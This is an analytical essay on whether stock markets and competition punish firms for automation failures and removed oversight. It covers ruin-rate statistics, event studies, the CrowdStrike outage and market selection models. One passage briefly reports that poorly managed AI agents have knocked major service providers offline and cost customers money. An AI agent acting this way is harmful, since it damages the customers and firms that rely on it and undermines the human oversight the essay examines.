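The biggest obstacle to estimating how often automation failures ruin firms is the lack of a denominator, the number of firms that ran the same risk. The best counts available for any of the cases do not supply it. The Korean regulator estimated that algorithms did about 40% of the trading in the options that ruined HanMag, but not how many firms ran them, or how many ran them without price limits. Everbright's software supplier had 17 other brokers and four futures companies as customers, according to Finextra, but Everbright's order system was custom-built, so those 21 firms may not have run the same risk. Packet Storm's *Amazon glitch leads to items being sold for almost nothing* quotes RepricerExpress's advertised count of more than 2,025 sellers, but they traded in eight markets and the fault did not affect all of them.

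The number of firms ruined by automation failures is also uncertain. Companies settle privately with customers and suppliers, and a small firm that closes after a bad month seldom explains why. HanMag left an unusually full record because its bankruptcy trustee spent nine years in court. The count depends on the definition of an automation failure too. Someone who classifies HanMag as human error and Zillow as bad strategy will find far fewer cases than someone who includes both.

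None of these cases involved a general-purpose AI agent, the kind of system that companies began to give real authority in 2025 and 2026. Alfi and Cone (2026) report in *Mapping the unknown* that poorly managed agents have already knocked major service providers offline and cost their customers money. But they write that nobody knows the scope or cost of AI incidents, because nobody tracks them consistently. Companies' public filings describe AI risks in generic language, and the public incident databases rely partly on volunteers. Nobody can therefore say with confidence how many firms AI agents have ruined, if any.

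### A few large losses dominate the total

Even a complete list of failures would be hard to average, because one failure can cost more than all the others combined. Park (2022) reported that 29 South Korean brokers had 1,136 errors in their customers' trading software over five years, which cost 26.8 billion won in total. HanMag lost 1.7 times as much in under three minutes. The average error in Park's data cost about 24 million won, or $17,000, and adding HanMag as one more event would nearly triple that average. The comparison is imperfect because the errors Park counted mostly harmed customers, while HanMag lost its own money. Still, someone who studied only those five years would have concluded that software errors were a nuisance that did not threaten any broker's survival.

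Banks' operational losses, which come from errors, fraud, lawsuits and broken systems, are similarly lopsided. Most are small, and a few very large ones make up much of the total. In the 2000s, statisticians who fitted curves to losses pooled across banks sometimes got tails so heavy that the curve had no finite average. When that happens, the average does not settle down with more years of data, because each new record loss pushes it up.

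The break-even condition depends on the average cost of a failure. A firm that relies on its own experience will usually underestimate this cost, because most firms have never had their worst possible loss.

### What a clean record can rule out

A record with no ruins still contains information. Let a firm-year be one firm operating for one year, and suppose that every firm has the same yearly probability r of ruin and that ruins are independent of each other. The chance of getting through n firm-years without a ruin is

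(1 − r)ⁿ

The highest r that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the upper limit at 95% confidence, and statisticians call the approximation the rule of three.

Suppose 500 firms automate a task and none is ruined in ten years. The true ruin rate could still be as high as 0.06% a year (3 in 5,000 firm-years), because even at that rate, with three ruins expected, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none. A single ruin would raise this upper limit to about 0.095%.

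The break-even probability for the firm that saved $10 million and risked $460 million was about 2.2% a year, which is 36 times the upper limit of 0.06%. At 0.06% a year, a $460 million loss would deter only a firm that saved less than $276,000 a year. Ruling out a rate of 2.2% takes only about 138 firm-years without such a failure, or 14 firms over ten years.

This calculation favours the displacement argument, but its assumptions could easily be wrong, especially the assumption that all 500 firms ran the risk. If only 20 had removed oversight, the record contains 200 relevant firm-years, and the upper limit rises to 1.5% a year. That is close enough to the break-even rate that a slightly larger loss or a slightly smaller saving would reverse the answer. An industry-wide ruin rate can understate the risk of removing oversight if most firms have kept it.

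Automation failures also penalize firms that survive them. Everbright lost most of a year's profit and Zillow lost $881 million, but a count of ruined firms would include neither. The break-even condition should include such losses, because a comparison based on ruin alone understates the penalty for recklessness.

The assumption of independence fails when firms share software. The sellers who used RepricerExpress were hit by the same fault in the same hour, so even if none of the 2,025 had closed, their survival would be closer to one independent observation than to 2,025.

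The newest systems have the shortest record. If 100 firms had let AI agents act without approval for a year and none had been ruined, the rule of three would still allow a ruin rate of 3% a year, which is above the break-even rate in the example. A manager could not yet tell from that record whether dropping oversight was worth the risk.

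## Do stock markets punish firms after safety and technology failures?

Economists can use share prices to estimate what failures cost the firms that survive them. When a listed company has an accident, the fall in its market value is investors' guess at the total cost to its owners, including fines, repairs, lawsuits and lost customers. Economists have measured such falls since the late 1960s with a technique called the event study.

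### How an event study works

A company's shares may fall on the day of an accident simply because the whole market fell. An event study therefore measures the abnormal return, the part of a share's price change that general market movements do not explain.

The researcher starts with a period well before the accident and estimates how the share normally moves with the market:

expected return = α + β × market return

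Here α is the share's usual daily drift and β is its sensitivity to the market. A β of 1.2 means that the share usually gains 1.2% when the market gains 1%. In *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025) estimated α and β from 250 trading days ending 50 days before each attack made the news, so that the attack could not distort them. As is common, they also adjusted for the different behaviour of small firms and of firms whose shares are cheap relative to their accounting value.

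The researcher then calculates, for each day around the event,

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

and adds up the results over a window of a few days to get the cumulative abnormal return. Suppose a share has a β of 1.2 and an α of zero, and news of an accident arrives on day 0.

| Day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +0.5% | +0.6% | +0.4% | −0.2% |
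| 0 | −1.0% | −1.2% | −4.0% | −2.8% |
| +1 | +1.0% | +1.2% | +1.7% | +0.5% |

The cumulative abnormal return is −2.5%. If the firm was worth $2 billion, the accident cost its owners about $50 million.

One event proves little, because share prices move for many reasons. If this share's abnormal return typically differs from zero by 2% on an ordinary day, its three-day total typically differs from zero by about 3.5% (2% × √3), which is more than the 2.5% fall. Researchers therefore average over many events. With 100 similar but independent events, the typical error in the average shrinks to 0.35%, and an average fall of 2.5% would be about seven times that. This ratio is the t-statistic. Researchers usually treat a value above about 2 or below about −2 as statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it.

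The choice of benchmark can also distort the measured penalty. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026), in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*, give the example of Intel, which announced long delays to its next generation of chips in July 2020. Intel's shares fell sharply, and those of its rival AMD rose. An industry index that includes AMD would therefore overstate Intel's expected return and make its abnormal return look worse than it was. Conversely, if one firm's accident makes investors nervous about its whole industry, the index also falls and hides part of the penalty. That could easily happen with AI, because many firms use the same few models.

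Knight Capital's shares fell 75%, so much that adjusting for any market benchmark would make little difference. The terms of its rescue imply that the fall removed about $760 million of market value, over $300 million more than the trading loss it had announced. Investors apparently expected the departure of customers and lenders, and the cost of any rescue, to account for the extra loss in value. Knight is an extreme case, and event studies of less famous failures find much smaller falls.

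### Explosions and cyberattacks

Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali cite a 2010 study by Capelle-Blancard and Laguna of 64 explosions at chemical plants and refineries around the world between 1990 and 2005. They report that the owners' shares fell by an average of 0.76% on the day of the explosion and 1.26% on the following day. The second figure may be a running total, in which case the two-day loss was about 1.3% rather than 2%. Either way, the average drop was no larger than a firm's shares might fall in an ordinary bad week. Explosions are a useful comparison for automation failures because the firm's own equipment fails and outsiders can see it.

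Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali studied 776 news reports of cyberattacks on American listed firms from 2012 to 2022. The average abnormal return was −0.15% on the day of the report and −0.30% over the three days around it. It was −0.39% over 11 days and −0.19% over 21 days, but neither figure was statistically significant. This could mean that the shares recovered, or simply that longer windows contain more unrelated news.

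The paper's average one-day loss of $309 million is a poor guide to the deterrent for smaller firms. It is the 0.15% fall multiplied by the firms' average market value of $206 billion, and a few giants raise that average a lot. The largest was worth $2.3 trillion. For a firm worth $2 billion, the same percentage fall is a loss of $3 million.

Direct costs are usually small as well. In Romanosky's study of more than 12,000 cyber incidents, the average cost was $6 million and the median was $170,000, about what a typical firm spends on computer security in a year. If most incidents cost so little, it may be rational for firms to spend modestly on preventing them.

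Some differences between firms fit poorly with the idea that markets discipline the careless. Investors punished a firm's first attack more than its later ones, and firms with strong data-privacy policies more than firms with weak ones. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali suggest that firms reform after a first attack, and that investors feel let down when a supposedly secure firm gets hacked. These explanations are plausible, but they also mean that a firm that never claimed to be careful, and that investors already expect to fail, is punished less than a careful firm that was unlucky. More severe attacks did lead to larger falls in share price, which is consistent with market discipline.

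### What happens when the statistics are corrected

In the preprint *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues studied the same years and reached a more sceptical conclusion. They filtered 106,248 news headlines by computer and by hand, leaving 167 incidents at 73 firms. The average three-day fall was between 0.7% and 0.9%, depending on the benchmark and estimation method. Ordinary t-statistics ranged from −1.9 to −2.6, so most of these falls appeared statistically significant by the usual standard.

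Those t-statistics assume that different firms' abnormal returns are unrelated and that a share is no more volatile around an attack than at other times. Both assumptions may be false. Hacked firms are often in the same industry, so their shares tend to move together, and 100 related events contain less information than 100 unrelated ones. Some firms' shares also fall sharply on news of an attack while others barely move or rise, so a researcher who judges the average abnormal return by the volatility of an ordinary month will be too confident in it.

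The correction that Maréchal and colleagues use deals with both problems:

t = Ā√n / (s × √(1 + (n − 1)r))

Ā is the average abnormal return, with each return divided by that share's normal volatility, and n is the number of firms. The term r is the average correlation between the firms' unexplained returns, and s measures how widely the scaled returns vary across events. When attacks make shares more volatile, s grows and t shrinks.

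For a subset of 48 firms with a full trading history, the average correlation between returns was only 0.012, but correcting for it divides the t-statistic by about 1.25, a reduction of a fifth. In one estimate, the t-statistic went from −2.58 to −2.10 after correcting for correlation, and to −1.23 after also correcting for the extra volatility. None of the average falls was significant after the full correction.

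Cyberattacks may still cost shareholders money. The correction left the estimated fall at about 0.8% but widened the uncertainty around it. Very roughly, a t-statistic of −1.23 is compatible with anything from a small gain to a loss of about 2%. The correction for correlation may also be too strict, because it matters most when events happen on the same days, and these incidents were spread over almost nine years.

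The two studies disagree less than their headline results suggest. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's t-statistic of −2.22 is the average change of −0.303% divided by 3.8%/√776, where 3.8% is the spread of the 776 results. That spread comes from the days around the attacks, so it includes the extra volatility, but the calculation treats the attacks as unrelated. Their result is therefore fragile rather than wrong. I read the two studies together as showing an average penalty of well under 1%, possibly zero.

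Data breaches, in which outsiders obtain private information, were the exception. Maréchal and colleagues put the average loss from a breach at 1.3%, or $1.9 billion. But they tested eleven types of incident, and only data breaches had a statistically significant effect, at the 10% level in one estimate and the 5% level in another. Even if none of the eleven types had any effect, there would be a good chance that at least one would pass such a test by luck. Their estimated loss for healthcare firms is larger, at 5.2%, but not statistically significant by the usual standard.

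A three-day window may also be too short for the damage to appear. Maréchal and colleagues cite a study by Lending, Minnick and Schorno, which found that firms' shares lagged by 3.5% over the year after a data breach. Banks lost deposits and other firms lost sales. Market discipline predicts this kind of gradual loss of customers, but over a year unrelated events can also affect the share price.

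### Failures of AI systems

Cyberattacks are an imperfect stand-in for over-delegation, because the firm is partly the victim of a crime. A few researchers have studied AI failures directly. In *Are companies better off with AI?*, Song, Deng and Wang (2024) examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the failures reduced the companies' market value. Small firms lost proportionately more than large ones, and recent failures caused larger losses than older ones. Accuracy failures caused the largest losses, followed by safety, privacy and fairness failures.

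That order makes sense if investors care mainly about sales. An inaccurate product drives away customers, whereas an unfair one often harms people who were never customers, such as rejected job applicants. But the order is less certain than the overall result. If share prices vary as much after AI failures as they do after cyberattacks, the average over 120 events has a typical error of about 0.35%. Splitting the events evenly into four types would leave 30 of each and double the error to 0.7%, which is as large as many of the effects in this field.

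*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports an average cumulative abnormal return of −21.04% at five American financial firms that had AI incidents. A loss that size would make most managers more cautious, but an average of five firms can depend almost entirely on one. If one firm's shares fell 75%, as Knight Capital's did, and the other four fell 7.5% each, the average would be −21%. The result shows that AI incidents sometimes coincide with very large losses at financial firms, but it should not be used as an estimate of the typical loss.

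Durongkadej and colleagues also found that firms with AI incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow than other firms. The incidents may have caused this, but firms already in trouble may also cut corners, as HanMag did. The rest of the financial industry lost only 0.13% over three days. Investors either thought the problem was confined to the five firms or expected rivals to gain enough business to offset any new doubts about AI.

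*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Jiang and co-authors that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed the risk. Investors may have already marked the shares down, and so learned less from the incident. In that case the market still punishes the risk, but earlier. The companies that disclose may also be different. Research described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Firms Disclose About Their Use of AI* (2024) found that larger firms are more likely to disclose their AI projects, and a single incident moves a large firm's shares less. If large firms are also more likely to disclose AI risks, their size could explain the result.

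Some evidence suggests that investors demand higher returns in advance for bearing AI risk. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) measures how strongly each firm's shares move with financial news about several kinds of AI risk. The shares most sensitive to news about misinformation earned about 0.5% a month more than the least sensitive, after adjusting for other known influences on returns. The paper interprets this difference as compensation for holding shares that do badly when AI-related trouble spreads. It did not find the same pattern for every kind of risk.

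Half a percent a month is about 6% a year, a much heavier burden than a single fall of 0.3%. When investors demand higher returns, they pay less for a firm's shares, so it becomes more expensive for the firm to raise money. This could be a strong incentive to be careful, but only if being careful lowers the return investors demand. The measure captures a firm's exposure to AI news in general, so a careful firm in an exposed industry might have to offer returns as high as a reckless competitor's.

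### What share prices miss

Event studies cover only companies with traded shares. Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 AI incidents from public databases and found that 6,771, about three quarters, involved no company registered with the SEC. OpenAI, which has no traded shares, was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet, Google's parent. Cruise's accident could affect only the share price of its much larger parent, General Motors. Most sellers who used RepricerExpress were too small to have traded shares.

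Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could match to company filings. An error that would cripple a small firm may move the share price of a company worth trillions by less than its usual daily fluctuations, so the company's managers would see no penalty even if the error caused considerable harm.

Share prices also reflect only the costs that fall on shareholders. In November 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, threatening their income. An event study of Alphabet's shares would capture that harm only if investors expected it to lead to lawsuits, fines or lost advertising. The same is true of harm to neighbours injured in an explosion or people whose stolen data is sold.

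A fall in a firm's share price also does not show that anyone became more careful. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali argue that firms typically reorganise after an attack, and note that the chief executive of Equifax, a credit-reporting company, resigned after a breach exposed the data of 143 million people. A new chief executive might restore human checks, buy better automated safeguards or just hire a better public relations firm, and the share price would look much the same in each case. The price may also recover, as it did at the security company CrowdStrike after its faulty update of July 2024.

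### How the penalty compares with the saving

An event study gives a rough value for L, the cost of a failure to the firm, in the break-even condition. Suppose removing human oversight saves a firm 0.5% of its market value each year, or $10 million for a firm worth $2 billion. The table shows how often the firm could have an extra failure before the losses cancelled the savings, if each failure cost as much as failures did in the studies.

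| Type of failure | Fall in share price | Extra failures the saving would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks (776 reports) | 0.3% | 1.7 a year |
| Cyberattacks (167 incidents) | About 0.8% | One every 1.6 years |
| Chemical explosions | 1.3% to 2% | One every 2.5 to 4 years |
| AI incidents at five financial firms | 21% | One every 42 years |
| Knight Capital | 75% | One every 150 years |

How strongly the market discourages delegation depends almost entirely on which row of the table best describes a failure of delegation. If the usual loss is like that from a cyberattack, a firm could have a failure every other year and still come out ahead, so the market would hardly discourage it. If the loss is like Knight's, one extra failure in a century would leave the firm worse off. The upper rows come from much larger samples, but most of their events did not involve handing decisions to machines.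 The lower rows are more relevant, but Knight is in the table because it is famous, and the five financial firms are too few to represent other firms.

A mixture is more likely than either extreme. If one failure in 50 were like Knight's and the rest like the typical cyberattack in the larger study, the average fall would be about 1.8%, mostly because of the Knight-like events.

If investors expect the $10 million annual saving to last and want a 10% return, they will value it at $100 million, which adds 5% to the share price of a firm worth $2 billion. That is more than the average loss in either of the cyberattack studies or after a chemical explosion. The gain may not last, because rivals can make the same saving and competition may pass it on to customers. The research described by CLS Blue Sky Blog found that firms which disclosed AI projects later grew faster in sales and employment,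 but also had more volatile share prices. This is consistent with AI raising both returns and risk, though fast-growing firms may talk about AI more.

A firm's share price can also drop without any accident if investors fear that it will fall behind. In early February 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a tool for legal work such as reviewing documents and tracking compliance. Shares in Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer, which sell legal information and software, then fell. Johannesson and colleagues interpret this as investors reassessing how well these companies would compete. The episode suggests that the stock market pushes managers towards automation as well as away from careless uses of it. It doesn't show that investors object to human oversight, since the three companies risked losing customers to a new product.

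## Why did CrowdStrike recover from the July 2024 outage?

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, released a faulty update that crashed more than 8 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency phone lines. Its shares fell 32% over the next 11 days, erasing $25 billion of market value, according to Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026). This exceeded the 21% average fall at the five financial firms that had AI incidents, but was less than half of Knight Capital's. Knight lost its independence within a year, but by November 2026 CrowdStrike was worth more than twice as much as before the outage and had agreed to buy another security company for $43.9 billion.

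### How one file crashed 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, installs a program called a sensor on each of a customer's computers to watch for attacks. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so that it starts before any malicious software can. A fault in the kernel can crash the whole computer, whereas a fault in an ordinary program usually closes only that program.

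CrowdStrike updates Falcon in two ways. New versions of the sensor go through long testing, including Microsoft certification. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends the sensor small files describing new patterns of suspicious behaviour. It treats these files as data, not code, so it can respond to a new kind of attack without releasing a new sensor.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to a counting error. In February 2024 the company released a sensor that could handle a new type of pattern. The type's definition listed 21 fields to compare, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. This did no harm at first because every pattern had a wildcard in the 21st field, which matches anything, so the sensor never looked for the missing value. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a pattern that required a specific value in that field. The sensor tried to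 read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

An automated checker had passed the new file because it too was built on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values. Earlier tests had missed the mismatch because they all used a wildcard in the 21st field. Several files of the same type had also worked on customers' computers, but none had used the 21st field, so five months without a crash did not show that the system was safe.

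Several simple checks would have caught the error. CrowdStrike could have compared the number of fields with the number of values when it built the sensor, or stopped the sensor from reading past the end of its list. It could also have tested each field with a specific value, or run each new file through a real sensor before release. It wrote the first check on the day of the outage and added the second within six days, so the fixes were probably easy to make, although a missing check is much easier to spot after a crash than before one.

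Releasing the file in stages would have limited the damage even if no test had anticipated the error. CrowdStrike now tries each new file on a small group of machines, then on larger ones, and withdraws it if problems appear. If the first group had contained 1% of the affected computers, the file would have crashed about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. A staged release would not have repaired those machines, many of which needed someone to reset them.

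Staging also delays protection against new attacks for customers who receive updates later. Speed was part of what CrowdStrike sold. According to Mondaq's *Western District Of Texas Dismisses Putative Securities Class Action Against Cybersecurity Company*, shareholders who sued the company quoted its promise that Falcon was "updated automatically and remotely, without customers needing to reboot or manage updates". Customers had delegated decisions about changing their computers to CrowdStrike, which relied on software to check the change. No advanced AI system made a bad judgement in this case, so it is about the release of automated updates and only indirectly about AI.

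### Who paid for it

ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed* puts the cost to affected companies at $5.4 billion, without naming who made the estimate. Delta Air Lines, which had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, says it lost about $500 million, but it is suing CrowdStrike and so has a reason to choose a high figure. ITPro reports that Delta cancelled 5,000 flights, while Reuters reports more than 7,000.

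CrowdStrike's own costs were much smaller. The *Commitments and Contingencies* note in its March 2026 annual report lists outage expenses of $60 million in the year to January 2025 and $118 million in the year after, net of insurance. The total of $178 million is about 3% of $5.4 billion. The company described its settlement offers to customers as "immaterial" and expected insurance to cover all of them. The $178 million may not include the cost of the "commitment packages" it also gave customers.

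Knight paid for most of its own mistake, but CrowdStrike's customers and their customers paid for most of this one.

Slower growth after the outage probably cost CrowdStrike more than its legal and technical bills. The company measures its size by annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions. In its results for the quarter to July 2025, CrowdStrike reported that recurring revenue had grown 20% in the year since the outage, including $221 million added that quarter. Sci-Tech Today's *CrowdStrike Q2 FY2027 Earnings* reports that the company added $333 million in the same quarter of 2026, when growth was back to 25%. If recurring revenue had also grown 25% in the first year after the outage, CrowdStrike would have ended that year with about $195 million more in yearly subscriptions, making it about 4% larger.

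The 25% benchmark is a guess. Fast-growing companies tend to slow down as they get bigger, so some of the gap may have had nothing to do with the outage. But growth without the outage might have been higher than 25%.

These figures give very different values for L, which is what a failure costs the firm in the break-even condition. A 32% fall worth $25 billion implies that CrowdStrike was worth about $78 billion before the outage. The table is again based on the assumption that a firm saves 0.5% of its market value a year by skipping safeguards.

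| Measure of the cost | Share of market value | Extra failures the saving would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in share price over 11 days | 32% | One every 64 years |
| Slower growth, if never made up | About 4% | One every 8 years |
| Outage expenses to January 2026 | 0.2% | About 2 a year |

The middle row is probably closest to the truth, but also the least certain. The fall in the share price reflected what investors feared in July 2024, including lawsuits and departing customers, and most of those fears did not come true. The expenses leave out lost sales. Managers may pay least attention to the cost of slower growth because they are never billed for it.

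Investors could also overlook the expenses. The adjusted profit figures that CrowdStrike and stock analysts emphasise exclude the costs of the outage.

### The recovery

In the latest quarter, which ended on 31 October 2026, CrowdStrike's recurring revenue rose by $419 million to $6.26 billion, up 27% on the year, according to *CrowdStrike Aktie*, a German stock market report. The chief executive, George Kurtz, called it the best quarter in the company's history, TNOnline's *CrowdStrike reverte prejuízo, supera projeções e anuncia acordo para aquisição de empresa* reported.

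In late November 2026, CrowdStrike was worth about $200 billion, at least two and a half times its value before the outage. finanzen.at's *CrowdStrike* (2026) lists a share price of 192.28, equivalent to 769 before the company split each share into four in July 2026. TNOnline's figures for profit and profit per share imply about 1.04 billion shares. The company's value would be higher if finanzen.at was quoting in euros.

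Demand for computer security has grown, partly because companies want to protect their AI systems, so CrowdStrike might have been worth even more without the outage. But the rise in its share price shows that the outage did not stop it from raising money or expanding. CrowdStrike is buying the network security firm Zscaler entirely with its own shares. If regulators and shareholders approve, the deal will bring in about 8,000 customers that don't yet use CrowdStrike's products.

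### What the courts did

Courts could have moved more of the loss onto CrowdStrike, but so far they have moved very little.

Shareholders sued on 30 July 2024, claiming that CrowdStrike had misled them about its testing. They quoted former employees who said the company had "no test plans and no quality assurance team" and put speed first. Judge Robert Pitman dismissed the case in January 2026. He found that two statements about meeting federal security requirements could plausibly have misled investors, but that the shareholders had not shown an intent to defraud. Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage* reports that he also considered bad management alone insufficient for such a claim. The shareholders decided not to amend their complaint or appeal, so the judgment is final.

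American securities law punishes companies for deceiving investors, so a careless company could keep its risk under that law low by making few specific promises about its testing, without testing any more. One of the disputed statements was a single mention of a "quality assurance team" in a passage about accessibility. The judge thought no reasonable investor would have taken it to mean that the team tested software updates.

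Airline passengers sued CrowdStrike for negligence and public nuisance. Judge Pitman dismissed their case in June 2025 because federal law overrides state-law claims about airline services. CrowdStrike explained in its statement on the ruling that Congress wanted to spare airlines a patchwork of state rules. Computer Weekly concluded that the decision protects CrowdStrike from its customers' customers. That seems too broad, since the law covers airlines and would not stop a hospital patient from suing. The passengers' appeal was still pending in March 2026.

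Delta's lawsuit is the most serious one left. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let it proceed on claims of gross negligence and computer trespass, but dismissed most of the fraud claims. Software contracts usually cap what a supplier owes when its product fails, but a customer who proves gross negligence can often recover more, so a win for Delta could encourage other customers to sue. CrowdStrike has countersued, pointing out that other airlines recovered faster, and both it and Microsoft say Delta turned down offers of help. In March 2026 the two sides were still gathering evidence.

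Even a complete victory for Delta might not hurt CrowdStrike much. Delta says it lost $500 million, only slightly more than the $474 million of free cash flow CrowdStrike generated in the quarter to October 2026. Delta has also asked for punitive damages, which could raise the total.

Governments have put little pressure on CrowdStrike. The Justice Department ended its examination in September 2026, while the SEC's scrutiny continued, according to Insider Monkey's *CrowdStrike (CRWD) is Clearing Hurdles. Can its Financial Momentum Do the Rest?*. Both agencies had requested information about the outage and about how CrowdStrike accounted for certain sales. The US government also investigated Delta and closed that inquiry in June 2026, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

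Another airline, United, is arguing with its insurer over who should bear its losses. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that the insurer told a court in Illinois that other parties had already compensated United in full. If the insurer's claim is true, the cost passed between several parties, and the one that finally paid may have had no influence over how CrowdStrike tests its software.

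### Why customers stayed

Knight's customers could send their orders to another firm the next morning, and many did. Leaving CrowdStrike takes much longer, because a customer has to choose a new product, replace the sensor on every computer and retrain its security staff, all without leaving gaps for attackers. Large organisations have many thousands of computers to switch, and according to the shareholders' complaint, CrowdStrike's customers included the federal government, 43 state governments and more than half of the 500 largest American companies.

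Customers pay CrowdStrike by subscription, so its income continued while they decided whether to leave. That gave it time to repair the fault and make amends. Knight Capital relied on short-term funding and had less than a week to recover from its own failure.

Leaving CrowdStrike might not have made a customer any safer. Customers learned a lot from the outage about CrowdStrike's testing, but nothing about its competitors'. By the end of August 2024 CrowdStrike had repaired the fault and started releasing its content updates in stages, so it may have been less likely to repeat the accident than a rival that had never had one. Staying was sensible for a customer who reasoned this way, but if all customers do, a careless firm can keep its market after one enormous failure.

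Many customers also bought more. CrowdStrike sells a flexible subscription called Falcon Flex, which lets customers add products as they need them. By October 2026 it accounted for more than $2.8 billion of recurring revenue, and customers who switched to it had increased their spending by over 40% on average. Using more CrowdStrike products makes it even harder for them to leave.

A supplier's failure also puts less pressure on each customer when it hits the customer's competitors at the same time. Airlines disrupted on 19 July lost less business to rivals that were disrupted too. Delta was an exception, which fits this explanation because its problems lasted longer than other airlines' did.

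### The case that the market did discipline CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike changed its behaviour quickly, as market discipline would predict. Within three weeks it had published a detailed account of its mistakes, begun staging its releases, hired two outside firms to review its code, and started a review of its whole process from development to release. No regulator or court had ordered any of this, whereas regulators pushed Knight and Cruise into their changes. CrowdStrike is therefore better evidence than either that a firm will reform without being forced.

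The slowdown also supports this view. A year in which growth falls to 20% is a real penalty for a company whose share price depends on fast growth, and the threat of losing more customers gave CrowdStrike a strong reason to reassure them. On this reading, customers could have an effect without leaving in large numbers.

It is hard to say how much of CrowdStrike's reform came from the market penalty. Almost any software company would fix a bug that had crashed millions of computers, even if its share price had not fallen. The staged releases and outside reviews went further, so they are better evidence of market discipline. But fear of lawsuits could also explain the timing, since shareholders and passengers had both sued before CrowdStrike published its account of the outage.

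Most of the changes added automated safeguards, but one gave some control back to people. Customers can now choose when and where new files reach their computers, so an airline could wait until others have tried a file before installing it on its own servers. The option helps only customers who use it, and those who wait go longer without the latest protection. Nothing suggests that CrowdStrike became more cautious about automation in general. ITPro reports that it planned to cut 500 jobs, about 5% of its staff, as part of a shift towards AI.

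Other technology companies do not seem to have learned enough from the outage. In November 2025 Cloudflare, which manages web traffic, changed a configuration file for one of its security systems. The file grew larger than expected, spread across Cloudflare's network and caused the company's worst outage in six years. Computer Weekly noted the resemblance to CrowdStrike's accident 16 months earlier, which was one of the most widely reported software failures ever.

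## Does competition favour firms that survive or firms that grow fast?

CrowdStrike recovered from its outage because its growth more than made up for the damage. If that is typical, a few spectacular collapses will not stop an industry from filling up with reckless firms. Economists have debated since 1950 which firms survive competition.

### The market selection hypothesis

Armen Alchian compared the economy to natural selection in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He did not assume that managers know how to maximise profit, because they can't foresee the future. Firms that happen to make money survive and firms that lose money disappear, whatever their managers intended. The survivors only have to do better than their actual competitors, a point Blume and Easley quote in their survey *Market Competition and Selection* (2007).

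Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that firms which maximise their returns prosper and attract money to expand, while others shrink, so economists can safely assume that firms behave as if they maximised profit. This is the market selection hypothesis, and both sides of the argument about delegating to AI rely on something like it.

Tjalling Koopmans objected in 1957 that if natural selection is the reason to believe in profit maximisation, economists should model the selection and see what it produces. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter pointed out in 1982 that the most profitable practice may change with market conditions, and that those conditions depend on which firms survive. A company that keeps human reviewers might earn less than its rivals for years, then more once a scandal makes customers nervous.

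The hypothesis holds in some models. *Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition* (Luo, 2009) models an industry whose firms choose their output at random, never change it, and leave when their accumulated profits turn negative. If firms are small, entry is cheap and enough time passes, almost all the survivors are efficient firms that happened to pick the profit-maximising output. But in Luo's model a bad choice reduces profits in every period, whereas a firm that drops oversight may lose nothing for decades and then lose everything in a morning, which is much harder for a market to select against.

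### Why a firm that maximises profit eventually fails

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, added chance and bankruptcy. A firm in their model starts with some capital and earns money at a rate that is positive on average but fluctuates randomly. The owner decides how much to withdraw as dividends, and the firm goes bankrupt if its capital reaches zero. Maximising profit means maximising the expected value of all future dividends, discounted at the market interest rate.

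In the simplest version, money left in the firm serves only as insurance against a run of losses. Each extra dollar is worth less as the reserve grows, so at some level, which Dutta and Radner call b*, another dollar is worth as much inside the firm as it is paid out to the owner. The best policy is to pay out nothing below b* and everything above it, so the firm's capital never exceeds b*. Each time it returns to b*, there is some chance that a run of losses will take it to zero before it gets back. Because this risk recurs, the firm is certain to fail eventually, and the expected time until it does is finite.

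Suppose a firm earns $10 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $20 million, and the interest rate is 5%. Under Dutta and Radner's formulas, b* is about $84 million. A firm that starts at b* lasts about 120 years on average, and its future dividends are worth $200 million today.

A more cautious owner could start with the same $84 million and withdraw a steady $5 million a year. The chance that such a firm never fails is

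1 − exp(−2(m − w)y / s)

where m is average yearly earnings, w is the yearly withdrawal, y is the starting capital and s is the variance of yearly earnings (here 20², or 400). The formula requires m to be larger than w, since otherwise the firm is sure to fail. This firm has an 88% chance of lasting forever, but its dividends are worth only about $94 million today. The owner gives up more than half the value of the firm for a good chance of immortality.

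The same formula gives a rule for oversight. Suppose human checks cost $2 million a year. The cautious firm's annual surplus falls from $5 million to $3 million, a cut of 40%. The checks improve its chance of survival only if they reduce the variance of its earnings by more than 40%. If they reduce it by less, they make bankruptcy more likely.

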